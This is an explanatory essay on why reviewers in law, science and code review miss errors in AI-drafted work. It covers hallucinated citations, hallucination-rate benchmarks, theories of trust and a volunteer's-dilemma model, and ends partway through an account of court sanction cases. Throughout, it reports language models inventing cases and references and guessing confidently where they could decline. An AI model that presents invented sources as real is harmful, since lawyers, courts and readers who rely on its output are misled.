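# Presumed good faith in the review of AI-generated work

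## What reviewers take on trust, and what AI drafting changes

In law, science and software, a second person usually reviews work before anyone relies on it. A senior lawyer reads a junior's brief before it goes to court, referees read a paper before a journal publishes it, and programmers read one another's code before it joins a shared program. These reviewers normally presume good faith, meaning they assume the author is honest and, in most cases, able and careful too. Since 2023, courts and publishers have repeatedly found errors in AI-generated work that had already passed such review, including references to court cases and papers that do not exist. Reviewers may have missed these errors because they presumed good faith, or because they were overworked, unsure whose job it was to check, or too trusting of the AI.

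Review here means reading another person's work in order to approve, sign, publish or merge it. Verification means testing a claim against something other than the author's word, for example by opening a cited case or running the code. Either can happen without the other. A partner in a law firm may improve every paragraph of a brief and never learn that one of the cited cases does not exist, because the sentence citing it would read the same if the case were real. A clerk may confirm that all the cases are real without judging the argument.

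### How the three kinds of review work

A court brief is a party's written argument, and it relies on citations to statutes and earlier decisions. Often a junior lawyer researches and drafts it, a senior colleague edits it, and a lawyer responsible for the case signs and files it. Some firms add a cite-check, in which someone looks up each authority before filing. The judge's staff and the opposing lawyers then read the brief, and the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for faults.

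At a scientific journal, an editor screens each submission and sends the promising ones to referees, typically two or three researchers in the same field who work unpaid. The referees write reports, the authors revise, and the editor decides. Large computer science conferences run a similar process on a fixed timetable, giving each reviewer a batch of papers and setting one deadline for all the reports. Referees judge mainly from the manuscript and do not normally repeat the experiment.

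A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a developer submits for review before it is merged. A platform such as GitHub displays the change line by line against the existing version. Automated tests usually run, another developer comments or asks for changes, and someone with the necessary rights merges the result. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) trace the practice back to the formal, in-person code inspections of the 1970s. Code review has more verification built in than the other two because the tests run the code, though they catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

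### What a reviewer presumes

Trust in a colleague's work bundles together three presumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

The presumption of good faith is the working assumption that an author is not trying to deceive. A referee who reads that 212 patients completed a trial does not suspect the author of inventing them.

The presumption of competence is the working assumption that an author has the skill to do the work properly. For example, a partner who asks a tax specialist for two pages on depreciation does not reread the statute to check that the specialist understood it.

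The presumption of diligence is the working assumption that an author has checked the work before passing it on. For example, a programmer reviewing a colleague's pull request assumes that the colleague has run the code at least once.

A fraudster may be skilled and careful. An honest beginner may check everything twice and still get the law wrong, and an honest expert may send off a draft without rereading it.

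Professions rely on these presumptions mostly because the alternative is to do the work twice. If a brief cites forty authorities and each takes ten minutes to find and read, checking them all takes nearly seven hours, before the reviewer considers the argument. Programmers' estimates give a rough idea of how much time reviewers have. Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank, and the median respondent reported about three hours of code review a week. The figure is only approximate because the sample was not random and the hours are self-reported, and it does not show that three hours is too little. Nearly half of the respondents (47%) expected to spend more time on review in five years, and many of those who wrote comments expected AI to produce more code for them to read.

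Reputation made the shortcut reasonable. People who work together for years learn whose drafts need a close reading, and a lawyer or researcher caught being careless suffers for it afterwards. Dorner and colleagues write that trust in code review has traditionally rested on knowing the contributor and sharing a context with them. Social theories of trust add reasons such as courtesy and standing, but the plainest reason is that trust saves effort.

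Sometimes the reviewer has no reputation to go on. Many conferences hide authors' names from referees, and anyone can send a pull request to an open-source project. The reviewer must then judge the author by the work itself. Correct terminology, a tidy reference list and code in the house style all suggest an author who knows the field and took care.

### How a language model produces a reference to nothing

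A hallucinated citation is an AI-generated reference to a source that does not exist or does not contain the words or holding attributed to it. This includes an invented quotation attributed to a real case, which reviewers will miss if they confirm only that the case exists.

Chatbots can present false information in a convincing form. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. Each gave a plausible machine learning title, a university and a year, but all three titles and all three years were wrong.

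The explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. The format of a reference recurs in every bibliography, so a model learns it well. Which title belongs to which author and year follows no pattern, so a model can get it right only if the training text contained that fact, preferably many times. Kalai and colleagues use a model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid, and prove that its rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this bound implies that a model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate at least as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, we should expect false answers on at least 20%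 of them. The proof assumes training text free of errors, so cleaner data would not remove the problem.

A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", and later training could in principle teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Human raters may also discourage it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and models trained on their preferences learn to sound confident. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic result, a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof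 does not estimate how often a given model will err in ordinary use.

Errors in AI-generated references follow a pattern that is awkward for reviewers. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) used a work's citation count as a proxy for how often it appears in training text. The accuracy of generated references rose with the logarithm of that count, began to change markedly at around 90 citations, and levelled off near 1,200, beyond which the model reproduced records almost word for word. The model got titles and first authors right at the lowest counts, needed far more repetition for journal names and numbers, and hardly learned publication years at all. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), a related experiment with the older model GPT-4.1, found near-verbatim recall of computer science papers above roughly 1,000 citations. Its instructions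 left the model no way to decline, which encourages invention, so it is poor evidence of how often false references arise in normal use.

Mistakes therefore concentrate in references to little-cited works, which reviewers are also least likely to know from memory. A false reference may combine a real researcher's name and a plausible title with the wrong journal and year, and a reader who recognises the name has some reason to read on without checking it.

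### How often current models guess

Models have improved a great deal since the first chatbots, but leading ones still differ widely in their readiness to guess. A benchmark from an independent testing firm, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers law, health, software engineering and three other broad fields. It consists of 3,000 open-answer questions, which models answer without tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's "hallucination rate" sets aside the questions that a model answers correctly. Of the remainder, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

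hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next models came three weeks later, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

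These figures give false answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so a rate of 11% on the rest comes to about 5 false answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together, these imply about 65 correct answers and 17 false ones per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more false ones, and a user who has come to rely on its many correct answers gets little warning of the false ones.

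The benchmark also does not predict how many false citations a finished brief or paper will contain, because its questions are deliberately hard and a model with web search can look up a source it would otherwise have to recall. The figures do show that, in late 2026, a confident answer from some of the best models could still be wrong.

### An honest author and a false reference

A junior lawyer might ask a model for authorities on a point of procedure and receive six cases, each with a court, a year and a one-sentence summary. The lawyer might believe the tool had looked them up, or mean to check them and run out of time, and send a partner a draft citing a case that does not exist. The partner would be right to presume that the junior would not invent a case and knows how to do legal research, but wrong to presume that the junior had been diligent in checking the citations. Something similar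 happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which a lawyer signed a filing that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT.

An author can be acting in good faith even when the work is false. Before language models, somebody had to deliberately invent a fictitious case with a full citation and a quoted passage, so trusting the author's honesty was very nearly the same as trusting that the case existed. An honest author might mistype a page number, but the citation usually still pointed to something real nearby. With AI drafting, a wholly fictitious source can reach a reviewer without anyone having meant to deceive.

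AI drafting also weakens the evidence that reviewers used to draw from good presentation. Polish used to take work. To cite a decision properly, a lawyer generally had to find it, or at least find someone else who had cited it, and a programmer who wrote clear comments had usually thought about what the code did. Polish was therefore some evidence of care, though it never guaranteed it. Long before AI, authors were copying references from one another's lists without reading the works cited.

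An example with invented numbers shows how that evidence disappears. Suppose authors check 80% of their drafts, and 90% of checked drafts look polished but only 30% of unchecked drafts do. The chance that a polished draft was checked is then 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%. If AI drafting raises the share of unchecked drafts that look polished to 90% as well, that chance falls to 80%, the same as before the reviewer saw the draft, even though authors are no less honest or careful.

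A colleague's record similarly loses some of its value. Ten years of reliable briefs are good evidence of how someone researches by hand, but weaker evidence of how they handle six plausible cases that an AI produced in a few seconds.

### Trust in the colleague and trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. The presumption of diligence is trust in a person, and a reviewer can hold it without knowing that a machine was involved. If the partner in the example believes that the junior found and read all six cases, automation bias cannot explain why the partner signed, though it may well explain why the junior passed the cases on. A false citation can get through review because the author trusted the tool and the reviewer trusted the author.

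The two kinds of trust should respond differently to disclosure. A reviewer who learns that a model wrote a passage has less reason to assume that the author worked through it line by line, and so more reason to verify it. A reviewer inclined to automation bias may instead check it less carefully. Without disclosure, it is seldom possible to tell from the published paper or merged code which kind of trust the reviewer relied on, or whether they just had no time. This is even harder with pull requests, because one change can mix lines that a developer wrote with lines that a model suggested. Dorner and colleagues expect reviewers to find it increasingly difficult to tell human judgement from automated suggestion, and propose clearer attribution of who, or what, contributed each part.

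## Theories of why reviewers do not check

Most theories relevant to unchecked work are older than language models. They concern lying, testimony, politeness and the organisation of science, so it takes some care to apply them to a partner reading a junior's brief or a programmer approving a colleague's code.

### Belief as the default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe one another unless something makes them suspicious, and that they usually do not even think to doubt. He thinks this serves them well, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without this trust. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the philosophy website IAI, he calls assessing every piece of incoming information "an unthinkable burden".

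The theory began with an experiment that Levine ran as a graduate student with Steven McCornack. They made some participants suspicious, and even the most suspicious group leaned towards belief. If reviewers behave the same way, a general warning to be careful with AI will not get them to open many citations.

In a 2014 article he listed events that can end the default: an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, an incoherent message, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from a third party. A hallucinated citation from an honest junior rarely triggers any of them. The junior has no motive to invent a case and no reason to seem dishonest. The case supports the argument because the junior asked the model for support, and only a reader who knows the case law or looks it up will notice that it conflicts with the facts.

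Some psychologists doubt that honesty is the default. Verschuere and Shalvi (2014), in *The Truth Comes Naturally! Does It?*, suggest that people may tell the truth naturally only when they have no clear reason to lie, and that lying may become automatic when it brings a large gain. Their argument applies more to invented trial data than to a citation that its author believes is real.

Levine built partly on experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which seemed to show that people accept a statement automatically and reject it, if at all, afterwards. Participants read sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Those who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, object that knowing such a sentence was false was of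 no use to the participants, so they had no reason to spend effort on it. When later experimenters used sentences whose falsity would tell the reader something, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

A reviewer has more at stake than someone memorising vocabulary. The default probably best describes how reviewers treat the parts of a document that look like background, and many readers treat a string of citations at the end of a sentence as background.

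### Depending on people who know more

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational not to check. In his basic example, A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reasons to think that A has done the necessary work. Hardwig holds that B is then justified in believing the claim, even if B could not follow the evidence. But B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself, so a chain of such reliance is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

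His main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five regional groups to analyze the data. He writes that many of the physicists on such a paper will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He also describes most footnotes that cite references as appeals to authority, and observes that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it seems wrong.

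In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig wrote that this reliance presumes the other person is truthful, competent and conscientious, and has a fair sense of what they do and do not know. The first three correspond closely to the presumptions of good faith, competence and diligence. In *The Presumption of Assurance* (2021), Faulkner gives a simpler account, in which someone who trusts a speaker presumes that the speaker is truthful and in a position to know. A junior who passes on a model's citations without reading them may be truthful without being in a position to know.

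A hallucinated citation leaves Hardwig's chain without an end. Nobody along it has read the case, because there is no case.

Philosophers disagree about how much support a hearer needs before taking someone's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) explains that reductionists deny that testimony has authority of its own, so a hearer must find support in perception, memory or inference. Anti-reductionists think a speaker's word can be enough when nothing counts against it. A reductionist would ask what reason the partner has to think that this junior checks AI output.

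Using Hardwig to excuse reviewers also raises a more practical problem. His argument is strongest where the person relying on others could not do the check, as with a layman and a particle accelerator, but a partner can look up a case in ten minutes. Hardwig also writes that bias and bad faith matter less among peers because "they will be found out" when peers test one another's arguments, which is true only if some peer does the testing.

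### The case that people do filter what they are told

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, an alertness to the risk of being misinformed that starts working as soon as someone speaks. They reject the idea that people trust first and doubt only on special occasions, because they doubt anyone could recognise those occasions without already being on the lookout. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another but also monitor one another's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive.

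Hearers direct some of this vigilance at the source. A reliable informant has to be competent and benevolent, and ideally a hearer would judge both afresh for each topic and situation. That takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the person. Hearers also compare the content with what they already believe.

A reviewer can assess both the source and the content properly and still miss a hallucinated citation. The source is a capable colleague with good intentions, and the content agrees with what the reviewer thinks the law is. It may agree more neatly than a real case would, since real cases tend to have awkward facts.

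Sperber and colleagues suggest that people are alert mainly to what they hear face to face and often overlook problems that arise when information passes along a chain. Each person in the chain may have good reasons to trust the one before, but those reasons can fail, so confidence in the original source should fall as the chain grows. If each of three links is 95% reliable and they fail independently, the information at the end is only about 86% reliable. Sperber and colleagues also argue that agreement adds evidence only when people reach their views independently. Three signatures on a brief are not three independent checks if all the signers relied on one junior's research.

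In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian replied that this vigilance achieves little. He accepts that people watch for deception, but research on lie detection has found only a few weak cues to it, and people are bad at spotting lies. He concludes that if hearers are seldom deceived, it is mostly because speakers are honest. Deliberate scrutiny works well when it happens, but it is rare because it takes a lot of mental effort. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, answered that hearers' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest.

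The two sides are arguing about honesty. Michaelian expressly leaves open how well people guard against incompetence, which matters more when an honest author hands over a false citation. Sperber and colleagues remark that other people are mistaken no more often than we are, so blindly relying on their competence should generally be beneficial. A reviewer with that outlook would watch for spin and self-interest but let a careless citation through. The threat of exposure doesn't help much either, because it deters authors only from passing on what they know or suspect to be false, and so would not deter a junior who believes the six cases are real.

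### Courtesy, favours and professional doubt

A reviewer who has doubts may still not voice them. In *Politeness* (1987, first published in 1978), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson start from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. People want approval from others and freedom from imposition, and an act that goes against either wish is a face-threatening act. Asking "Did you actually read these cases?" goes against both, because it hints at carelessness and demands an explanation.

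Brown and Levinson estimate the weight of a face-threatening act, such as questioning someone's work, by adding the social distance between the two people, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. The heavier the act, the more likely the speaker is to soften it, hint at it or drop it. A junior should therefore find it hardest to question a senior's citations.

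The linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide objected that this account rests on Western ideas of the individual, whereas polite forms in Japanese largely mark a speaker's place in a relationship. A more important limit for reviewers is that a check threatens face only if the author finds out about it. A law partner can search a legal database without telling anyone, so courtesy explains reluctance to question the author much better than it explains reluctance to check privately. It matters most when a check needs the author's help, as when a referee wants the raw data, or when others can see the question, as they usually can on a pull request.

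Reviewers also have to deal with the same people later. Gouldner (1960), in *The Norm of Reciprocity*, analysed the rule that people should help, and should not harm, those who have helped them. Gouldner hypothesised that this rule is part of all moral codes and examined how it helps to keep societies stable. Among reviewers it could lead to an exchange of leniency, since reviewers are also authors and a quick approval may earn them one in return. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, describe a healthier exchange in code review, in which contributors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give scarce attention in return. AI tools strain this exchange because they make changes easier to produce without necessarily making them easier to review.

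One weakness of reciprocity as an explanation is that it does not settle what counts as a favour. A colleague does the author a great service by catching a false citation before the judge does, so the same norm could support strict checking. Gouldner also came to think that societies need a norm of helping people who can give nothing back, and unpaid refereeing partly depends on such a norm.

Science has an explicit norm against accepting claims on trust. In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton named organised scepticism as one of four norms of science, requiring scientists to suspend judgement and examine claims by empirical and logical standards. He attributed the rarity of fraud in science to scrutiny by fellow experts rather than to unusual virtue in scientists. Where this norm holds, doubting a colleague's claim is part of the job and not an insult. Sperber and colleagues similarly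 describe peer review and court procedure as institutional forms of vigilance, though they add that an author's reputation too often sways referees.

Scientists do not always live by Merton's norms. Ian Mitroff interviewed researchers who studied the Apollo moon rocks and reported in 1974 that they also valued opposite traits, including stubborn commitment to one's own theory. Referees may also be sceptical selectively, criticising a paper's reasoning at length without opening any of its references. A referee who believes that the scientific community checks everything has less reason to check anything personally.

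### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule brings these theories together. A reviewer checks when

p × L > c + s

where p is the chance of a defect as the reviewer sees it, L is the loss if the defect passes, c is the cost of checking and s is the social cost of seeming to distrust the author. The theories of belief and testimony mostly bear on p, while politeness and reciprocity bear on s. Organised scepticism lowers s, and could even make it negative where finding a fault earns credit.

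Suppose looking up one citation takes ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $150 an hour, so c is $25. If a false citation would cost $5,000 and nobody minds the check (s = 0), checking pays once p exceeds 25 ÷ 5,000, which is 0.5%, or one false citation in 200.

Undisclosed AI use makes reviewers underestimate p, the probability of an error. In an invented example, a citation is false 0.1% of the time when the author researched it by hand, and 2% of the time when a model supplied it and nobody looked it up. A reviewer who assumes the author researched it by hand expects a loss of $5 and does not check. One who knows a model supplied it expects a loss of $100 and checks. A vague suspicion may not be enough to prompt a check, because a reviewer who sees a 20% chance that the citation came from a model arrives at a p of 0.48%, just under the threshold.

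Courtesy raises the chance of error needed to justify a check. If awkwardness and lost goodwill add the equivalent of $100 to the cost of checking, a check is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 2.5%. Even a reviewer who knows that a model supplied the citation, and correctly estimates a 2% chance of error, would then skip the check. Disclosing the model's role corrects the reviewer's estimate but does not remove the social cost of checking. Making checks routine lowers that cost because a routine check accuses no one.

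The calculation so far assigns the whole loss to the reviewer, but a client, a journal's readers or a program's users often suffer much of L, while the reviewer bears c and s in full. If only $1,000 of the $5,000 falls on the reviewer, the threshold with s = 0 rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. The rule also assumes that a check always finds the defect. Opening a case settles whether it exists, but code can pass its tests and still be wrong. If a check finds only half of the defects, the threshold doubles. Few reviewers work any of this out. The rule describes their incentives, and a habit of not checking that formed when p was low may persist after p has risen enough to make checking worthwhile.

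### Several reviewers and one check

When there are several reviewers, the chance that somebody else will check gives each a further reason not to. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled such situations in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). He connected his model with diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané's term for how each bystander to an emergency feels less obliged to act when others are present.

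In the model, n reviewers each gain b if at least one of them checks, and each one who checks pays c, which is smaller than b. No choice is best whatever the others do. A reviewer should check if nobody else will, and should not if somebody else will. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, all of them abstain with the same probability q, and q has to leave each reviewer indifferent between the two choices. Checking yields b − c for certain. Abstaining yields b unless the other n − 1 reviewers all abstain as well, so it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Setting the two equal gives

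q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the probability that nobody checks is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If a check costs a tenth of what it is worth, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Reviewers | Chance that each one abstains | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

A single reviewer with the same costs and benefits would always check. Adding reviewers raises the chance that nobody does, although that chance never exceeds 10%. It also wastes effort, since five reviewers make about 2.2 checks between them on average. The problem is worst when a check is only just worthwhile. If c is half of b, the chance that nobody checks is 25% with two reviewers and 42% with five.

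These results assume that the reviewers are equal, that they choose simultaneously and that one check suffices. Actual reviewers often act in turn, and a later reviewer who sees an earlier approval may assume the earlier reviewer checked, because the approval is visible but the work behind it is not. Reviewers are also rarely equal. A partner's hour costs more than a junior's, so both may expect the junior to check. The game also has equilibria in which exactly one reviewer checks and the rest rely on that person, but the reviewers have to agree on who it will be. Naming someone in advance solves this, while equal signatures, like those of the five lawyers in the Lexos patent case, may leave it unclear in practice who will check.

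Some people would rather do the job themselves. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put participants in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to all but one member of each group. They then asked who would give up $1 ($4 in other sessions) to help the person left out; one volunteer per group was enough. Depending on the conditions, between 15% and 36% of participants offered at the first possible moment, which suggests they preferred to be the one who helped. Publicly naming the donor raised the share from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4.

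Bergstrom and colleagues argue that people eager to help explain the success of large volunteer projects such as Wikipedia. A review team is much smaller. If 15% of reviewers are eager to check, a random group of five will include none of them 44% of the time. If 36% are eager, this still happens 11% of the time. Looking up a citation is fairly easy, so giving reviewers visible credit for it might help, but study participants giving away a few dollars are in a very different position from lawyers with other work waiting.

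### Rival explanations and what they predict

If reviewers miss errors because they presume good faith, competence or diligence, we would expect their checking to depend on who the author is. They would look harder at work by strangers and by people with a record of mistakes, and harder still once they learned that a model wrote the draft. They would also miss errors even when they had time to spare and accepted that checking was part of the job. Other explanations lead to different expectations.

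Reviewers may skip checks because they are overworked, since time spent on one citation is not available for the next. If workload is the cause, reviewers should miss more as the queue lengthens, the submission grows or the deadline nears, and extra time should help whoever the author is. They should also miss faults unrelated to trust, such as a gap in an argument that is visible on the page. Workload and trust can combine, since a busy reviewer has to choose whom to read closely. A fair test would vary the workload and the author separately.

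Reviewers may also not check because nobody asked them to. They may think their task is to judge whether the method supports the conclusion, and leave the reference list to the authors or the publisher. Such reviewers would skip the same items for everyone, including anonymous authors and rivals they distrust. A clear instruction to open the sources would change what they do without changing their opinion of any author. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, in which all the reviewers know that somebody should check.

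Automation bias lowers p, as presumed diligence does, but through trust in the tool. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that people can rely on automation too much or too little when their trust does not match what the system can do. If automation bias is the cause, reviewers should accept an error more readily when they think a machine produced the work, even if no colleague vouches for it, as when an AI agent opens a pull request on its own. A provenance label can therefore help distinguish the two explanations, since it should prompt more checking from reviewers who were relying on the author's diligence but not from those who trust the machine. The test is imperfect because a reviewer who reads the label may still assume that the colleague checked the model's output.

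If reviewers are simply careless, the errors they miss should show no consistent pattern by author or label. The same people would miss errors in most of what they read, including their own drafts. Sole practitioners who file AI-drafted work are a useful comparison. When one of them submits a false citation, presumed good faith cannot explain the error because there was no colleague to trust, though trust in the tool, haste or carelessness can. Reviewers' own explanations call for some caution, because trusting a colleague is a more respectable excuse than not bothering to look.

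## What lawyers said when nobody had checked the citations

People who approve a bad draft seldom have to explain themselves in public, but lawyers sometimes do. A US judge who finds an invented case in a brief can order everyone who signed it to explain how it got there, and the lawyers usually reply in declarations under penalty of perjury. Each resulting sanction order describes one failure in detail, including who read the draft, what they read it for and whom they relied on, but even many such orders cannot show how common each reason for failure is.

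### How a court gets an explanation

A lawyer who signs or files a paper in a federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer must believe this after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief is not enough if a reasonable lawyer would have looked further. A judge who wants to punish a violation without a request from the other side must first issue an order to show cause, which describes the suspected violation and lets the lawyer argue against a sanction.

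Federal courts disagree about how much fault is needed to sanction a lawyer when the judge raises the matter. In Kansas, carelessness is enough. The appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith if the lawyer no longer has a chance to correct or withdraw the filing. A lawyer who convinces the judge that they honestly trusted a colleague may therefore avoid a sanction under the New York rule, but can at most get a lighter one in Kansas.

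Several of the cases involve local counsel. A lawyer from another state can appear in a federal court for a single case if a member of that court's bar, called local counsel, sponsors them and signs the papers alongside them. In the federal court in Kansas, only local counsel can file these papers electronically, and the court's rules require local counsel to "participate meaningfully" in the case. An Oklahoma judge wrote that local counsel's signature gives a filing "a presumption of legitimacy".

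### A colleague of 25 years

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practise in the federal court in Manhattan, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague at the same firm, signed and filed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the legal work. On 1 March 2023, LoDuca filed an opposition that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up.

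In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that LoDuca had reviewed the document for style. LoDuca testified that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He read none of the cited cases, and there was no evidence that he asked Schwartz anything about the research. He trusted that the work of a colleague of more than 25 years would be reliable.

LoDuca trusted Schwartz more than his experience of him justified. He knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court, and neither man claimed that Schwartz had experience with the aviation treaty or the bankruptcy question central to the argument. Twenty-five years of state-court work is evidence of honesty and general care, but weaker evidence of competence in an unfamiliar field.

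Schwartz testified that he looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and could not find it, though it is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing. He assumed that ChatGPT had found the case somewhere he could not reach, perhaps because it was unpublished.

What happened next is harder to explain by trust. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, he gave that job to Schwartz too, then signed an affidavit attaching incomplete texts of all but one. He testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. Levine expects certain events to end default belief, including a warning from a third party. The firm received two warnings, and both times LoDuca handed the matter to Schwartz, whose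 work was in doubt.

Castel also found that LoDuca had falsely told the court he was on vacation to get more time. He held that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. LoDuca's lie is a reason for some caution about the rest of his account.

### An outline passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute in Los Angeles, the most senior lawyer on the team was a partner at Ellis George. He had a trial starting the day the brief was due, so he emailed an outline instead of a full draft to two lawyers at K&L Gates. He had prepared it partly with Google's Gemini, Westlaw's AI tool and CoCounsel. He did not mention these tools, and the K&L Gates lawyers did not ask. Nobody at either firm checked the outline's citations before filing.

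The K&L Gates partner declared that he did not doubt the citations because he had long worked with the sender and his firm. He also presumed that whoever finalised the brief would check the citations thoroughly. The associate who wrote the draft had once worked at Ellis George and believed that somebody there had already checked the outline's sources. Ellis George finalised the brief, and its partner assumed that the citations had been fully checked. The declarations therefore suggest both that the K&L Gates lawyers trusted a respected colleague and that each firm thought the other had done the check or would do it.

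By the associate's account, he did further research on Westlaw and confirmed that each case he found there was valid and supported the point. He did not do this for the cases in the outline, although they were for the same brief with the same deadline. The difference fits a presumption of diligence, but it may also have arisen because a lawyer who finds a case usually reads it in the process, whereas checking someone else's list is additional work.

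The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle the dispute over documents. He read the brief and found its authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, so he looked them up to learn more. About 9 of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

Wilner first asked about only two of the citations. The lawyers removed those two and refiled the brief that evening with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. The K&L Gates partner explained that he had expected the problem to be limited to those two and had blamed trouble with formatting and uploading. A third of the citations were defective, so checking a handful more would probably have revealed other errors.

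Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle" and the lawyers' combined conduct "tantamount to bad faith". He struck the briefs, denied the client's motion for document orders and made the two firms pay $31,100. He did not punish any individual lawyer or make the client pay.

### Five signatures on one brief

The fullest set of explanations comes from *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.*, an order that Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas issued in February 2026. Lexos was suing Overstock over patents on changing a cursor's appearance. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of a key term. Lexos's response contained eleven sets of errors, including a nonexistent Kansas case, invented quotations attributed to real cases, and real cases that did not support the points they were cited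 for. Some of the invented quotations also appeared in a second brief.

Five lawyers had signed both documents, and Robinson ordered each to explain why they should not be sanctioned. She publicly admonished all five. The table gives their accounts and the further penalties.

| Signatory | What he did with the brief on the expert | Why he did not check it | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Drafted it, using ChatGPT for case law | Family medical emergencies; he meant to check, or thought he had | $5,000; lost permission to appear in the court; must report himself to state disciplinary authorities and file new checking procedures |
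| Christopher Joe, lead attorney | Never looked at it | Seth was responsible for it, and Joe's firm banned AI | $3,000; must file new checking procedures for his firm |
| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel | Never looked at it | He was working on another motion and was abroad when it was filed | $3,000 |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read all of it on the day it was due | No citation drew his attention, and he relied on the drafters | $1,000 |
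| Michael Doell, associate | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | Nobody expected him to review a senior lawyer's research | None |

Seth had practised law for more than thirty years. He asked ChatGPT for cases as a "shortcut", then asked it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's motion. He did not tell the other lawyers. His mother and aunt were both in hospital and died that summer, so strain and lack of time were clearly part of the explanation. Robinson pointed out that Seth could have asked for an extension or for help from the other lawyers, but did not.

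Cooper's account is the best evidence in the case for a presumption of diligence. He read the whole brief and understood the argument but opened none of the authorities. In an earlier filing he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the original case and corrected the citation. So he was able and willing to check when something looked wrong, but the invented citations looked complete, with names, volumes, page numbers and dates. Levine's theory predicts this pattern. The deadline may have contributed too, since Cooper received the drafts on the day they were due.

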